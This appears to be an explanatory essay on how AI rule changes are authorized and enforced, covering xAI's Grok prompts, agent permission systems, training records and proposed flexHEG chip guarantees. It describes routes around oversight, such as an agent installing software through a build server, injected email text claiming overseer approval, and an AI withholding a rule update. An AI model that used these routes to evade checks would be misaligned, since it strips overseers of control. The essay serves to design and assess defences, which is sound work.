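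xAI was still more open than some of its competitors. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited it with regularly releasing the full text, and found that Google DeepMind and Meta released nothing about the prompts of their frontier systems. As of September 2026, however, xAI's GitHub page showed no update to the published prompts since 18 November 2025. The page doesn't reveal whether the prompts in use had stayed the same or the company had stopped publishing changes.

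A signature on the system prompt also doesn't cover the other text the model reads. xAI's published collection alone included separate prompts for the Grok 4 chatbot, the older Grok 3, the Grok account on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI inserts ahead of outside developers' requests. Someone could have changed Grok's behaviour by editing any of these, so the company in the running example would have to require signatures on all such text.

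Emails and web pages are harder, because nobody can approve them in advance. A message reading "the overseers have approved version 13" is only more text to the model. The model could be told to distrust such claims, but it might not follow that instruction. The reliable approach is to have separate software check any claim of authority before anything changes.

### Permissions: covering every route

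Permissions don't depend on the model's cooperation, and if the overseers sign the permission file, the software can detect unapproved edits. But it is hard to find every route to a result the permissions are meant to block. Suppose the company's agent can't install software on its own machine but can send jobs to a build server that installs whatever a job needs. The agent can then obtain the software without changing the signed permission file. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools for AI agents in public code repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Every tool the company connects is another route it has to put behind the enforcement point.

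The enforcement point also needs rules for whose permission counts. Surapani and colleagues describe five layers: the person making the request, the organization running the agent, the main agent, any agents it delegates to, and the tools. Each layer should have no more authority than the layer above passed to it. An employee might ask the agent for something the company forbids, and the company might have connected a tool that this employee isn't entitled to use.

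Tools complicate this arrangement because their output may contain a prompt injection. The software therefore has to check both whether the agent may take an action and whether the text that led to it had any authority. If the request for version 13 began with a line in a stranger's email, the overseers should know that before they approve it.

### Training: the furthest from the check

Signed hashes of the dataset and the finished weights let the company detect a substitution. But they don't show that the approved data produced the approved weights, because someone could have added more data during training.

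Closing that gap requires evidence about the computation itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on credible records of how a model was trained. Both companies use secure areas of a processor that can attest to the software running in them. The records therefore have the same weaknesses as attestation, including the risk that someone with physical access extracts the key.

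Even a perfect record would show only that the company followed the plan, not how the model will behave. A new model may behave differently under version 12 of the rule file than the old model did. If the company protects the rule file but lets a single engineer swap the model, that engineer can loosen the rules in practice without editing the file.

### Putting the rules inside the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving enforcement into the hardware that trains and runs AI models. In this design, called flexHEG, each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second computer, the *guarantee processor*, which would see all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. The guarantee processor could produce signed statements about the chip's work, such as "this model was trained with less than a certain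 amount of computation", without revealing the details. It could also enforce rules by stopping the chip.

If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. It could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

The party that approves rule changes could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of countries. In the most ambitious version, a few key states or a large majority of the participating states would have to sign every update. Each chip would stop working unless it received a new update regularly, perhaps every three months. The design combines threshold authorization with the expiry dates of a software-update system.

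Petrie and Aarne add that different kinds of update could require different approvers, and that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. As with the root file, a group that can pass one update could use it to put itself permanently in charge.

A flexHEG could cover the case that is hardest for the company, since the check would run on the same chips as the training. But a chip can enforce only rules about the computation that runs on it. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches for security flaws. The computation is the same whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

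### Deadlock, delay and abuse

Expiry dates are more dangerous when the approvers are rival governments. If they can't agree on the next update, every chip locks down when the current rules expire. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers letting fewer approvers than an update requires, perhaps only one, extend the current rules. That prevents a lockdown, but chips running on an extension couldn't detect that the approvers had agreed on a newer update. One government could keep old rules in force on those chips by extending them and withholding the update, much like the AI that withholds version 14.

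Requiring a majority for an extension creates a different problem, because any two of three approvers could refuse to extend the rules until the third gave in to their demands. No threshold removes both problems, since giving approvers more power to prevent a change gives them less power to prevent a shutdown. The document suggests a partial safeguard, in which each approver's signing device numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting updates.

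Physical attacks are another obstacle, because a chip's owner has unlimited time alone with it, unlike an AI that acts only through software. Petrie and Aarne note that a precisely timed electrical disturbance can make a poorly protected chip accept unsigned software. The enclosure has to prevent this even when the attacker is a government.

Building the hardware would also take years. The designers wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they roughly estimated that chips with built-in guarantee processors would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Only add-on hardware or changes to existing chips' software could come close to the target date, and both are easier to circumvent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also from 2025, describes flexHEGs as conceptual.

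Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about the general aim in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that countries can't yet verify one another's compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they consider would use simpler, single-purpose hardware and a data centre that all sides had inspected.

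The most serious objection is that the hardware could be abused if it worked. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse", but argue that requiring several major states to approve every rule would make it hard for any one of them to pursue its own political goals. They also describe a milder version that verifies what chips are doing but can't stop them, which in their view would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. However, this version would reveal a forbidden training run without preventing it, and prevention is the hardware's main attraction for enforcing decisions about constraint changes.

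### Whether the listed people should have the power

Suppose the list is accurate, three overseers read version 13 on trustworthy screens, and the enforcement point installs exactly what they approved. The company has then proved that the people on its list made the decision, but not that they were the right people to make it.

Grok illustrates the difference. In July 2025, xAI changed Grok's prompt again, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Users accused the company of tilting the chatbot to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). This time xAI itself had made the change, so a verifier that accepted the company's own approvers would have let it through, and users would have had the same complaint.

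One answer is that authority should come from whoever the system acts for. Surapani and colleagues treat the human user as the source of legitimate authority, and argue that people should be able to contest an agent's actions afterwards. Relying on the user's authority makes sense for an assistant that manages one person's email, but is less helpful when a rule protects somebody else. A user who wants help breaking into a neighbour's computer has no right to remove the rule against it, and no one counts the neighbour as an overseer.

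Strong protection for the list can also make this problem worse. Under the two-quorum rule of The Update Framework, the current overseers decide who joins them. If A, B and C start to use the AI for their own purposes, D and E can't remove them, and a more secure verifier will enforce their decisions more reliably. The company could give its board or a court the power to replace the whole list. But that power would be one more recovery route, and an attacker who could impersonate the board could replace the list without any overseer's approval.

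The company therefore has to choose how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other. A slow, public procedure for replacing the overseers is a reasonable compromise. A month's notice would give the real board time to object to a forged order. Three corrupt overseers would know that they could eventually lose their positions, but they could still do a great deal of harm in that month.

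For flexHEGs, the corresponding check is the ability to leave. Petrie and colleagues point out that a state able to make its own chips could gradually abandon the agreement by producing chips without guarantee processors. They count this as a limit on how binding the rules can be. The ability to leave would also protect such a state if the other approvers abused their power, but countries without chip factories would lack that protection.
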